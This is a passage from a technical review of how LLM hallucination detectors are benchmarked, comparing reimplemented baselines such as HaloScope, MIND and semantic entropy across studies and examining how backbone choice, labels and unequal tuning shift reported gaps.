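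Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran SAPLMA and DRIFT with twelve models from six families, ranging from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Every model has the same label counts, with 817 true and 817 false answers on TruthfulQA and 250 of each on HaluBench. This suggests that all twelve were given the same pre-written answers, although the appendix labels them as live generation.

SAPLMA's AUROC on TruthfulQA ranged from 0.634 with Gemma-3-4b to 0.874 with Qwen2.5-72B. On HaluBench it ranged from 0.792 with a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 to 0.935 with Gemma-3-12b. If the answers were indeed fixed, changing the model that reads them can move a probe's score by 24 points. The study's inconsistencies make the exact range uncertain, but the difference is about ten times the margin of error reported for SAPLMA on Llama-3.3-70B.

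A backbone that works well on one dataset may work poorly on another. Gemma-3-12b, the best on HaluBench, scored only 0.655 on TruthfulQA. The ranking of the two detectors varied less across backbones than their scores did. SAPLMA beat DRIFT on TruthfulQA with 11 of the 12 models. On HaluBench, where the two were much closer, DRIFT led with seven models and SAPLMA with four.

*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for detectors that use token probabilities. The researchers labelled 18,785 names, dates and other short units in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, and about 15% of the units were hallucinated. They then ran the same biographies through 17 open models and computed five uncertainty scores from each model's probabilities.

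In *HalluEntity*, the choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. The Focus score, which adjusts each token's uncertainty using the surrounding text, did best in every model family. For most families and scores, moving to a larger model improved results by less than 0.01.

The two studies differ on how much the reader matters, possibly because PARALLAX trains a new probe for each model, while the *HalluEntity* scores need no training. Another possible reason is that TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and a larger model may know more of the answers or have seen the public test questions in training. In both studies, though, the methods mostly kept the same ranking when the answers stayed the same.

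In *HalluEntity*, all 17 models read biographies written by another model, ChatGPT, so the results don't show how well the scores detect a model's own errors. *Grounding Probes* (2026) has the same limitation. It trains probes on "observer" models that read other models' document-based answers, and the probes reach AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. It doesn't test a probe on the model that wrote the answers, so the effect of using an outside model is unknown. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) also used an observer model, with a linear probe on its hidden state at the final full stop.

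*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) includes the model that wrote the text among the models that read it. Models split text into tokens differently, which is a problem for detectors that mark individual words. The researchers solve this by marking the character positions of false passages and then working out the token labels separately for each reading model.

### The same detector with different answers

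*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in Arabic question answering whose entries judge an answer using only the text of the question and answer. The detectors receive no other information from the model that wrote the answer.

The organisers supplied training answers from five models, including GPT-o3, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet. Both tests used new questions, answered in one test by models from the training set and in the other by two unseen models. The organisers' four baselines, all small language models fine-tuned as classifiers, scored lower on answers from the unseen models.

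| Baseline | Familiar models | Unseen models | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBERT | 0.764 | 0.721 | −4.3 |
| MARBERT | 0.747 | 0.739 | −0.7 |
| CAMeLBERT | 0.746 | 0.701 | −4.5 |
| mBERT | 0.701 | 0.687 | −1.4 |

Counting the competitors, nine of the 11 systems did worse on the unseen models. The winner also changed from REGLAT to NAMAA, whose score rose from 0.760 to 0.767.

This is modest evidence that detectors learn patterns specific to the models that wrote their training answers. The second test has only 412 answers, so each AUROC has a standard error of at least 0.02, and drops of 1 to 4 points could be due to chance. The two unseen models may also make errors that are harder for any detector to spot. Training a detector on other answers from those two models and testing it on the same 412 answers would show whether unfamiliarity caused the drops.

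Two studies of detectors that do read a backbone can be roughly compared, because both used Llama-3.3-70B and TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues had the model write its own answers and measured an AUROC of 0.658 for perplexity. Hussain and Kantarcioglu gave it ready-made answers and got 0.51 in one table and 0.54 in another for average log-probability, which ranks answers the same way as perplexity. The studies also differed in labels and numerical precision, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole gap.

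### Moving a trained detector, or changing one thing at a time

*CHORD* (2026) tested whether trained detectors work on other backbones without retraining, using SAPLMA, the semantic entropy probe and one other trained method on Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B. All three methods worked well on the model they were trained on but performed at nearly chance on the others. The models' hidden states have the same number of entries, but a given entry doesn't mean the same thing in each model, so there is no reason to expect a probe's weights to fit another model.

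Token probabilities have the same meaning in every model, which makes it easier to move a detector that uses them from one model to another. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) moved two trained detectors, GURI and LOS-Net, between Gemma, Llama and Ministral models without retraining. GURI, the paper's own method, scored higher than LOS-Net in 17 of 18 transfers.

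*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) makes a useful comparison of hidden-state detectors under four conditions: (1) a detector trained for the target model; (2) a detector trained on another model and applied to the target; (3) that same detector applied to its original model's hidden states as that model processes the target's answers; and (4) the transferred detector after a mapping, learned without hallucination labels, converts one model's features into the other's. The third condition is the important one here because it changes which model generates the answers but keeps the model whose hidden states the detector was trained on.

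Mrykhin and Malykh come closest to the full experiment. On TriviaQA, they had Qwen3-0.6B, 8B and 32B each read all three models' answers, then did the same with Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 12B. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers. But Qwen3-32B, the largest model, was usually the best reader for a given set of answers, even when another model had written them. They conclude that the size of the reader matters more than whether it wrote the answer.

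The grid doesn't fully separate the causes, because each detector was trained only on its own model's answers. When a detector scores another model's answers, their source is new to both the detector and the model processing them. A cleaner experiment would train every detector on the same mixture of answers.

Mrykhin and Malykh also draw conclusions about which model is best at reading the answers, but not about whether competing detection methods keep the same ranking across models. Testing that would require running several detectors on every pairing of answering model and reading model. OpenHalDet's pipeline already saves each backbone's answers and labels, so researchers could run the other backbones on those answers and compute perplexity and probe scores for each pairing.

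## How closely do reimplemented baselines follow the original methods?

Reimplemented baselines often don't follow the original methods very closely. For example, the main attraction of MIND is that it needs no human correctness labels. But in OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues trained it on correctness labels, and in PARALLAX, Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on labels derived from an entropy threshold. A score for any one of these three versions is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

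### Changes to seven detectors

The table compares the original methods with the versions in the two studies. NLI stands for natural language inference.

| Detector | Original | OpenHalDet | PARALLAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | Network trained on automatic labels from Wikipedia | Similar network trained on correctness labels | Network trained on labels from an entropy threshold |
| Semantic entropy probe | Logistic regression that predicts high or low semantic entropy | Logistic regression trained on correctness labels | Probe that predicts semantic entropy |
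| Semantic entropy | About 10 samples, clustered with a DeBERTa model | 5 samples, clustered with a RoBERTa model | Not tested without a probe |
| EigenScore | 10 samples, last token, middle layer, clipping | 5 samples, average over tokens, last layer, no clipping mentioned | Same basic formula, layer not stated |
| HaloScope | Size of projection onto a few main directions, then a small network | Size of projection, then logistic regression, tuned on the training labels | Reconstruction error |
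| SAPLMA | Three hidden layers, trained on true and false statements | Two hidden layers, trained on labelled answers | Logistic regression on one layer, chosen by cross-validation |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 20 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples |

Some changes to a baseline are harmless. Li and colleagues compute EigenScore with base-10 logarithms instead of natural ones, which divides every score by 2.30 but leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Changing what a detector learns from is much more serious.

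### MIND and the semantic entropy probe

Li and colleagues kept MIND's network almost unchanged, with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They kept the last token's state in the final layer as an input and added the average state over the whole answer. The addition probably matters little, since accuracy rose only from 71.2% to 71.9% when Su and colleagues averaged the same two states in a test on LLaMA-2-chat-13B.

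OpenHalDet's major change to MIND is in the training labels. It trains MIND on answers to questions from the same dataset used for testing, and the same judge labels both sets of answers as correct or hallucinated. The original MIND learns from Wikipedia continuations and has to transfer what it learned to the test dataset.

The semantic entropy probe changed in the same way. OpenHalDet's "semantic entropy probe" is an accuracy probe in the terminology of *ShED-HD* (2025).

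Readers could easily miss both changes, which appear only in the detailed descriptions. OpenHalDet's summary table still lists MIND as unsupervised and gives semantic entropy as the other probe's training signal.

In OpenHalDet, the semantic entropy probe and SAPLMA are both classifiers trained on correctness labels, so it is less surprising that they have the same average AUROC, 0.810, on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B. For the same reason, the probe's fall from third place on that model to twelfth on Llama-3.2-3B is not evidence that semantic entropy is hard to predict on the smaller model.

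PARALLAX's version of MIND differs from the original by training a network to separate high-entropy from low-entropy cases. This makes it much like a semantic entropy probe, and the two have similar scores in that study, with 0.53 and 0.52 on TruthfulQA and 0.67 each on HaluBench.

### HaloScope

To form their provisional groups, Du and colleagues subtract the average from each answer's hidden state and project the result onto the main directions. They score the answer by the squared size of this projection, with more weight on the stronger directions.

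Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaloScope as scoring reconstruction error, which is the part of f that the main directions leave out. Because the directions are at right angles to one another,

|f|² = (size of projection)² + (reconstruction error)².

Suppose two hidden states both have a squared length of 25. For answer A, the projection accounts for 16 and the error for 9. For answer B, the projection accounts for 9 and the error for 16. A is more suspect under the original idea, but B is more suspect if a larger reconstruction error counts as more suspicious. If all hidden states had the same length and we ignored the weights, the second ranking would exactly reverse the first. Real hidden states vary in length, so the reversal won't be exact, but the two scores still measure different things.

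The description also leaves out the trained classifier. Du and colleagues tested their projection score without one, and it did worse on all four of their datasets.

OpenHalDet's version is closer to the original because it also has a projection score, provisional groups and a classifier. But it uses the correctness labels of the whole training split to choose the number of directions, the cut-off and whether a large projection indicates truth or hallucination. The original used 100 labelled pairs for tuning and fixed in advance what a large projection would indicate.

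HaloScope's AUROC on TruthfulQA is only 0.54 to 0.61 across OpenHalDet's five backbones, compared with 0.79 in the original paper, even though these extra labels should help. One possible reason is that OpenHalDet uses the last available layer by default, while Du and colleagues found that performance on LLaMA-2-7b-chat peaked at around layers 8 to 14 and then declined. They also read a different part of each layer for OPT models than for LLaMA models, which raised AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.690 to 0.732 for OPT-6.7B. OpenHalDet doesn't describe a similar choice for each backbone.

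Two of HaloScope's three authors also worked on OpenHalDet, so the low scores are unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the method. The newer backbones and different labels may also have lowered the scores.

### Semantic entropy and EigenScore

Li and colleagues replaced the DeBERTa model in semantic entropy because it wouldn't run in their software environment. They kept the clustering rule, but the new model can still change the scores. If it classifies "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different in meaning, the entropy in the France example rises from 0.33 to 0.94. Li and colleagues don't report how often the two models give different results.

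Using the original DeBERTa model doesn't guarantee a faithful reimplementation either. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses it in what it calls the original detector, adapted to judge single claims. This detector draws 25 samples, sorts them by whether they support, contradict or are neutral towards the claim, and computes the entropy over these three groups. The entropy therefore measures whether the samples agree in their attitude to the claim, even if they agree that it is false. If the claim is that the capital of France is London and all 25 samples contradict it, they fall into one group and the entropy is zero, which is the lowest possible hallucination score.

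Rewriting a method from a secondary description can also reproduce errors in that description. The formula for semantic entropy printed in *ShED-HD* divides the number of samples in each cluster by the number of clusters instead of the total number of samples. With ten samples split nine to one, the correct shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33. The printed formula gives shares of 4.5 and 0.5 and an entropy of −6.4. The mistake may be only in the text, but anyone who implemented the formula as printed would build a broken baseline.

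OpenHalDet changes EigenScore's number of samples, sampling temperature, layer and way of combining tokens all at once, so it can't show which of these changes, if any, lowered the score.

PARALLAX's methods section describes ten random samples for several detectors, but its reproducibility appendix gives a temperature of 0 for all generation. At temperature 0, the ten samples would be the same apart from small numerical differences. EigenScore would then have almost no variation to measure, and SelfCheckGPT would be comparing copies of one answer. EigenScore's AUROC of 0.50 on four of the six datasets fits this. But PARALLAX's activation variance method, which also needs samples that differ, scores 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.82 on HaluBench, so the appendix is probably wrong about at least some of the runs.

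### Why benchmark authors adapt detectors

Li and colleagues explain that some methods depend on particular training data or need too much computation to run unchanged on 17 datasets ranging from trivia to code. They aim to keep each method's main input and scoring principle while running all detectors through one pipeline. They say the results may not match every configuration in the original papers.

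This is a reasonable aim, and some adaptations are hard to avoid. SAPLMA was originally trained on short statements about cities and animals, which have little to do with code or tool use, so training it on labelled answers gives it a fairer chance on those tasks.

The case for changing MIND is weaker. A researcher could have Llama-3.1-8B continue Wikipedia articles, train MIND on the results and test it on code, even though Li and colleagues write that MIND's automatic labels are tied to its source setting. Training would take a modest amount of data, since Su and colleagues got their best accuracy with about 4,000 examples. If the detector then failed on code, that would be a useful finding about MIND.

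OpenHalDet already stores five samples per question, which is enough to compute a rough semantic entropy for the semantic entropy probe's training set. Its cost table lists five extra generations per answer for the probe, although a probe trained on correctness labels doesn't need them. Li and colleagues may have measured a different version of the probe from the one they describe.

In a later comparison, OpenHalDet's MIND would be an unfairly strong baseline for a new detector that needs no labels. PARALLAX's version is trained without correctness labels, so it would be an unfairly weak baseline for a supervised detector.

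CCS originally learns from answers written by people. Du and colleagues also trained a version on the backbone's own answers, called it CCS*, and reported both. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7b-chat, CCS scored 0.613 and CCS* scored 0.680. CCS* was the stronger baseline in seven of eight comparisons. Reporting both versions is a better way to handle an adaptation because readers can see how much it changed the scores, which neither OpenHalDet nor PARALLAX reports for MIND.

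### Two benchmarks, two verdicts

OpenHalDet and PARALLAX report very different results for some detectors. On TruthfulQA, MIND has an AUROC of 0.81 in OpenHalDet with Qwen3-8B and 0.53 in PARALLAX with Llama-3.3-70B. On RAGTruth, SAPLMA scores 0.78 in OpenHalDet with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.46 in PARALLAX with Llama-3.3-70B.

The backbones differ in both examples, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps. Within OpenHalDet, MIND scores between 0.75 and 0.83 on TruthfulQA across all five backbones, and SAPLMA scores between 0.70 and 0.78 on RAGTruth across the four backbones tested on that dataset.

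A comparison on Llama-3.3-70B removes most of this uncertainty because both studies used that model on TruthfulQA and HaluEval. The table gives the AUROCs for nine detectors. For PARALLAX, the perplexity row uses average log-probability and the self-evaluation row uses P(True).

| Detector | TruthfulQA, OpenHalDet | TruthfulQA, PARALLAX | HaluEval, OpenHalDet | HaluEval, PARALLAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
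| MIND | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| PRISM | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| EigenScore | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| HaloScope | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

On TruthfulQA, the two largest gaps are for MIND (30 points) and the semantic entropy probe (26 points), the two detectors that OpenHalDet trained on correctness labels and PARALLAX did not. Every other gap is 15 points or less. The rank correlation between the two studies is about 0.2 for all nine detectors, and 0.6 to 0.7 without MIND and the semantic entropy probe. The correlations are rough because there are so few detectors, but they suggest that the change of training labels causes much of the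 disagreement about which detectors are best.

On HaluEval, however, all nine detectors score 15 to 32 points higher in OpenHalDet. Differences in detector code are unlikely to be the main cause, because even perplexity's score differs by 31 points. Perplexity has a simple formula, needs no training and leaves a programmer few choices to get wrong.

The answers and their labels are a more likely cause. Llama-3.3-70B generated its own answers in OpenHalDet, but PARALLAX used the dataset's existing answers. ChatGPT wrote those, so Llama's perplexity on them may be of little use. A mismatch between models also hurt MIND, whose correlation with human labels fell from 0.49 to 0.38 when Su and colleagues trained it for LLaMA-2-chat-7B on text from the base model.

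Several smaller differences could also contribute:

- Under OpenHalDet's rule for choosing the direction of each score, SelfCheckGPT's 0.43 on HaluEval in PARALLAX would become 0.57, which would shrink the gap from 21 points to 7.
- Hussain and Kantarcioglu compressed the backbones to 4-bit precision to fit them into memory, which slightly changes their hidden states and probabilities.
- PARALLAX uses one true and one false answer for each TruthfulQA question, and doesn't explain whether both stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. If they don't, a probe that recognises a question from training will tend to give the test answer the same label as its partner, which is always the wrong one.
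- OpenHalDet's TruthfulQA test set is small. With Llama-3.2-3B it has 154 answers, and MIND's 95% confidence interval there runs from 0.67 to 0.82. Gaps of 6 to 8 points could therefore be chance.

The same comparison is possible for SAPLMA and SelfCheckGPT on two more backbones. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA scores 0.77 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.86 with Qwen3-8B in OpenHalDet, but 0.66 and 0.67 in PARALLAX. SelfCheckGPT also scores about 10 to 13 points lower in PARALLAX. The gap is in the same direction on all three shared backbones, which makes it harder to dismiss as chance, but the studies still differ in code, answers and labels all at once.

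The disagreement about SAPLMA on RAGTruth is unresolved because Li and colleagues didn't run the 70B model on that dataset. If PARALLAX's probes received only the prompts from RAGTruth, as its description of the data suggests, the two studies tested SAPLMA on different tasks.

### The rerun with "corrected official code"

Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that the older detectors fail because of their methods rather than faulty code. As support, they mention an "April-2026 re-run with corrected official code", which they call decisive. They don't explain what was wrong with the official code, who corrected it, which detectors they reran or how much the scores changed.

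The remark also seems inconsistent with the rest of the paper. It appears in a sentence about MIND, HaloScope, the semantic entropy probe and two other detectors, but the methods section describes MIND as a reimplementation with entropy thresholds, and its account of HaloScope doesn't match the published method. Unless these descriptions are wrong, the authors didn't run the official code for these two detectors, and the rerun didn't test the original methods.

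According to the same sentence, scores are near chance on every dataset, but in the main table MIND, HaloScope and the semantic entropy probe each score 0.67 on HaluBench, well above chance for a balanced set of 500 answers. The identical scores are also odd because the three detectors have different designs, and a fourth, which prompts the backbone to verify its own answer, also scores 0.67.

Comparison with a similar probe also raises doubts about SAPLMA's HaluEval score. PARALLAX includes a second probe that also fits a logistic regression to hidden states from the upper layers, but averages over tokens and combines three layers. The two probes score almost the same on TruthfulQA (0.75 for SAPLMA and 0.74 for the other) and HaluBench (0.91 each), but on HaluEval SAPLMA scores 0.54 and the other probe 0.95. The last token's state might carry far less of the relevant signal on that dataset,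 but a fault in one of the runs could also explain the gap.

The original detectors may still perform poorly on modern backbones. OpenHalDet also finds HaloScope and EigenScore weak on TruthfulQA. But PARALLAX's low scores for MIND and HaloScope are not enough to show that the original methods are weak, because it is still unclear which methods PARALLAX ran.

### How to show that a rewrite is faithful

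The most convincing first test is to reproduce the original score in the original setting. For HaloScope, that means having LLaMA-2-7b-chat answer the TruthfulQA questions, labelling the answers with BLEURT at a cut-off of 0.5 and checking whether the AUROC is near 0.786. Neither OpenHalDet nor PARALLAX reports such a check for any detector.

How closely a reimplementation should match the published score depends on the test set. TruthfulQA provides only about 204 test questions, so a reimplementation tested on a different random quarter could miss the published score by up to about 9 points by chance, which could hide a serious mistake. TriviaQA is a better check because a quarter of it is about 2,490 questions, and chance differences should stay below about 3 points. The published score on TriviaQA is 0.774. Using the original split would make the check stricter on either dataset.

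Even an author who reimplements a baseline carefully may have to guess at details. Du and colleagues describe greedy decoding as their default in one place and beam search with five beams in another. These two ways of choosing the most likely answer can produce different text, and therefore different labels.

MIND should be easier to check, because Su and colleagues released their code and the hidden states that six models produced while writing the test passages. A researcher can test a rewritten classifier without running Falcon-40B again. But the size of the dataset is uncertain, because the paper reports 3,342 sentences in the text and a total of 3,582 in the table, where the rows for the six models add up to 3,437.

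Su and colleagues also report "AUC" without naming the curve, and some values don't look like AUROC. For GPT-J, SAPLMA has an AUC of 0.70 but a correlation of only 0.05 with the human labels. With 30% of sentences hallucinated and roughly bell-shaped scores, an AUROC of 0.70 would normally go with a correlation of about 0.3. The 0.70 also matches the share of correct sentences, which is the area under the precision–recall curve that guessing would get when detecting correct sentences. This doesn't explain every entry in their table, but it is a reason not to compare SAPLMA's AUCs there, which range from 0.30 to 0.70, with AUROCs from other papers.

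A rewrite that matches the published AUROC may still differ from the original method, because two different detectors can have the same AUROC. A stricter test is to run the official code and the rewrite on the same saved answers and compare their scores one by one. For a method without random steps, the scores should agree apart from rounding. A trained probe's scores normally vary slightly between random seeds, and running the original code with several seeds shows by how much. Worked examples in a paper allow a smaller check of the same kind. For example, a rewrite of semantic entropy should return 0.33 for the "Paris" example.

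Once the rewrite passes, its author can move to the new setting one step at a time, changing first the backbone, then the labels, then any part of the method that needs adapting. If HaloScope fell from 0.79 to 0.60, the scores after each step would show where the drop occurred. OpenHalDet made all these changes together, so its low HaloScope scores could be due to a method that suits only older models, a stricter labelling rule or a poor choice of layer.

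Formal reproducibility studies, in which an independent team tries to regenerate a paper's results, could do this work once for everyone. There appears to be none for semantic entropy, although researchers often use it as a baseline. The reruns of HaloScope and EigenScore in OpenHalDet and PARALLAX can't replace such studies, because both papers changed the methods to compare detectors under new conditions.

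## What happens to a reported gap when the baselines are rerun?

The gap usually changes, often by more than its original size, and it can reverse. When Du and colleagues introduced HaloScope, it beat semantic entropy by 16.5 points on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-chat-7B. Li and colleagues later ran both detectors on newer models for OpenHalDet, where HaloScope led by 4.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B and trailed by 4.1 on Qwen3-14B.

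### Tracing two baselines

Many later papers use HaloScope and semantic entropy as baselines. One of them, *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan et al., 2026), trained a probe on sparse autoencoder features of Gemma-2-9B and compared it with eight earlier detectors. The table shows HaloScope's results in its own paper and in four later ones.

| Paper | Backbone | Labels from | Dataset | HaloScope's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
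| HaloScope | LLaMA-2-chat-7B | BLEURT | TruthfulQA | 0.79 |
| Steer LLM Latents | LLaMA-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | TruthfulQA | 0.63 |
| OpenHalDet | Five Llama and Qwen3 models | GPT-4o-mini | TruthfulQA | 0.54–0.61 |
| PARALLAX | Llama-3.3-70B | The dataset | TruthfulQA | 0.51 |
| HaloScope | LLaMA-2-chat-7B | BLEURT | TriviaQA | 0.77 |
| OpenHalDet | Five Llama and Qwen3 models | GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 0.54–0.59 |
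| HalluSAE | Gemma-2-9B | GPT-4o, then people | TriviaQA | 0.79 |

All the later scores come from reruns, because Du and colleagues published no scores for these backbones. The only HaloScope scores that were probably copied are in the 2025 paper on structured reasoning consistency, where they match the originals. That paper has no second HaloScope score, so it can't be used to compute another gap.

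Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy with OPT models, and Farquhar and colleagues later reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for it over 30 combinations of model and task. The four papers below all reran semantic entropy.

| Paper | Backbone | Labels from | Dataset | Semantic entropy's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | LLaMA-2-chat-7B | BLEURT | TruthfulQA | 0.62 |
| OpenHalDet | Five Llama and Qwen3 models | GPT-4o-mini | TruthfulQA | 0.54–0.60 |
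| HaloScope | LLaMA-2-chat-7B | BLEURT | TriviaQA | 0.73 |
| The Illusion of Progress | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 0.83 |
| OpenHalDet | Five Llama and Qwen3 models | GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 0.70–0.79 |
| HalluSAE | Gemma-2-9B | GPT-4o, then people | TriviaQA | 0.72 |

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy never scores below 0.70, while HaloScope scores about 20 points lower in OpenHalDet than in its own paper. The next table shows the resulting gap between the two methods. A positive number means HaloScope scored higher on the same answers.

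| Paper | Backbone | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | LLaMA-2-chat-7B | +16.5 | +4.2 | +13.2 |
| HaloScope | OPT-6.7B | +21.1 | +2.3 | +7.8 |
| OpenHalDet | Llama-3.1-8B | +4.4 | −14.6 | +0.9 |
| OpenHalDet | Qwen3-8B | +2.5 | −12.1 | −7.2 |
| OpenHalDet | Qwen3-14B | −4.1 | −17.4 | +3.6 |

The table leaves out Llama-3.2-3B because its HaloScope scores may be duplicates of Llama-3.1-8B's.

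HaloScope's advantage over semantic entropy largely disappears in OpenHalDet. With Qwen3-8B, HaloScope leads on ten of the 17 datasets and semantic entropy on the other seven, and their averages are 0.585 and 0.588 respectively. This doesn't show that the original gap was an error, because the backbones, labels and detector code all changed.

In HalluSAE, HaloScope still beats semantic entropy by 7.1 points on TriviaQA with a fairly modern backbone. But Chen and colleagues rebuilt HaloScope as a classifier trained on 1,260 labelled HaluEval answers, far more labels than the original uses, so their result doesn't show whether the original method works on newer models. They also changed semantic entropy by grouping samples by the similarity of their sentence embeddings instead of testing whether the answers imply each other.

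### The gap with a copied score and with a rerun

Three of the papers introduced new methods, so we can see how copying HaloScope's original score would have changed their results. *Steer LLM Latents* adds a learned vector to the backbone's hidden states to separate true and false answers more clearly. Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduced a probe called DRIFT in PARALLAX.

| New method | Dataset | Its AUROC | Lead over HaloScope's original score | Lead over the rerun |
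|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer LLM Latents | TruthfulQA | 0.84 | About 6 points | About 21 points |
| DRIFT | TruthfulQA | 0.729 | −5.7 points | 22.0 points |
| HalluSAE | TriviaQA | 0.804 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |

DRIFT would lose to HaloScope's original score, but it beats the rerun by 22 points. The first comparison is invalid because the two scores come from different answers and different backbones. The second uses the same answers for both detectors, but PARALLAX's version of HaloScope doesn't match the published method. Neither gap is good evidence of how DRIFT compares with HaloScope as Du and colleagues designed it.

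*Steer LLM Latents* also changed both the backbone and the labelling rule from the original settings, so the 6-point gap is not meaningful. The 21-point gap is the relevant one. Its reliability depends on how well the older method suited the new backbone and how carefully the researchers tuned that method.

HalluSAE has the smallest difference between the two gaps, but this is partly luck. The researchers trained their probe and their version of HaloScope on HaluEval, so HalluSAE's TriviaQA test measures transfer. Du and colleagues had an easier task, because they trained HaloScope on unlabelled TriviaQA answers before testing it on TriviaQA. HalluSAE's AUROC on this test is 0.804 in the main table but 0.840 in an appendix. That 3.6-point difference is more than twice the 1.5-point lead in the main table.

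Chen and colleagues describe that lead as 1.9% and their lead on HaluEval as 10.1%. Both are percentages of HaloScope's score, and the HaluEval lead is 8.5 AUROC points.

Copying a baseline score from another paper can hide an improvement as well as exaggerate one. On TriviaQA, HalluSAE scores 8.6 points higher than the rerun of semantic entropy. It would lead by 1.4 points against Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.790, and would score 2.8 points below the 0.832 in *The Illusion of Progress*. All three baseline scores are labelled "semantic entropy", so an author who copies one can choose among them.

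### Unequal tuning

A rerun on identical answers can still be unfair if the authors tune their own method but leave the baselines at their default settings. The new method then benefits from the tuning as well as from its design.

Du and colleagues tuned HaloScope on validation pairs but left the baselines at their default settings. They also tried reading three parts of each layer and used the best part for each backbone in their main results. The chosen parts' scores in that comparison match the main results, so the test data seem to have influenced the choice.

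HaloScope read the layer's output for LLaMA but not for OPT-6.7B. On TyDiQA-GP with OPT-6.7B, this choice accounts for nearly all of its lead over SelfCheckGPT, the best baseline. HaloScope scores 0.810 and SelfCheckGPT scores 0.753, a gap of 5.7 points. With the layer's output, HaloScope would have scored 0.757 and led by 0.4 points. On TruthfulQA with the same model, its lead over the best baseline would have fallen from 9.3 points to 5.0.

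Du and colleagues strengthened one baseline, CCS. Without their improved version, HaloScope's reported gap on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-chat-7B would have been 16.5 points instead of 10.7.

Chen and colleagues went further by tuning all eight baselines with cross-validation. But HaloScope used layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, while HalluSAE used layers 23 to 35. It is unclear whether the search for HaloScope's settings covered HalluSAE's range. A test of HalluSAE on other layers suggests how much the choice of layers could affect the results.

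| Detector | Layers | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 23–35 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| HalluSAE | 29–41 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| HaloScope | 30–40 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

When HalluSAE and HaloScope use similar layers, HalluSAE's lead on HaluEval falls from 8.5 points to about 4, and HaloScope leads by about a point on TriviaQA. HaloScope might also have improved on layers 23 to 35. The researchers' plot of the layers averages over 900 hallucinated and 900 factual HaluEval answers, so they seem to have chosen HalluSAE's layers using all 1,800 answers, including the test answers.

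Choosing settings on the test set inflates a score even when the settings are equally good. Suppose an author tries ten settings with the same true AUROC, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.03. If the ten errors are independent, the best score will on average be too high by about 0.046, or 1.54 standard errors. In practice the settings are scored on the same test answers, so the errors are correlated and the bias is smaller, but it still favours whichever method had more settings tried.

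PARALLAX makes a fairer comparison between its new probe, DRIFT, and an older one, SAPLMA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say they fixed DRIFT's layers as fractions of the backbone's depth before seeing any results, but chose SAPLMA's layer by cross-validation, which gave SAPLMA the larger search. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B, SAPLMA scored 0.751 and DRIFT 0.729.

A good default is to give every detector the same number of tuning trials on the same validation answers, then run each one once on the test set. Methods with more settings may need more trials, so a paper should also report how many it used.

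### Earlier cases in machine learning

Researchers in other fields found similar problems when they retuned old baselines. Newer designs had reportedly beaten the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, at predicting the next word. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) ran an automatic search for good settings for the LSTM and two of its rivals. The results below are perplexities on the Penn Treebank (lower is better) for models with about 24 million parameters.

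| Model | Earlier published score | Score after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Network cell found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |
| LSTM | – | 58.3 |

The tuned LSTM beat the automatically designed cell, reversing the usual ranking. Its lead was 1.4 after the cell was tuned with the same kind of search. Using the cell's published score instead would have given a lead of 5.7 and exaggerated the LSTM's advantage.

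In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Properly tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

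In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) examined methods for training networks to place similar images close together. Papers in that field had often compared methods that used different backbones. On a dataset of bird photographs, changing the pretrained backbone from GoogleNet to BN-Inception raised accuracy from 41.1% to 51.1% before any metric learning. When Musgrave and colleagues used one backbone and tuned every method by cross-validation, a contrastive loss from 2006 scored 68.1% on the same dataset, and a 2019 method, multi-similarity loss with its own way of selecting examples, scored 67.7%.

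No study has done quite the same for hallucination detection. OpenHalDet tests its detectors on the same answers but doesn't tune them equally. The earlier cases suggest that equal tuning would shrink some published gaps, but they can't show which ones.

### How large a gap could chance produce?

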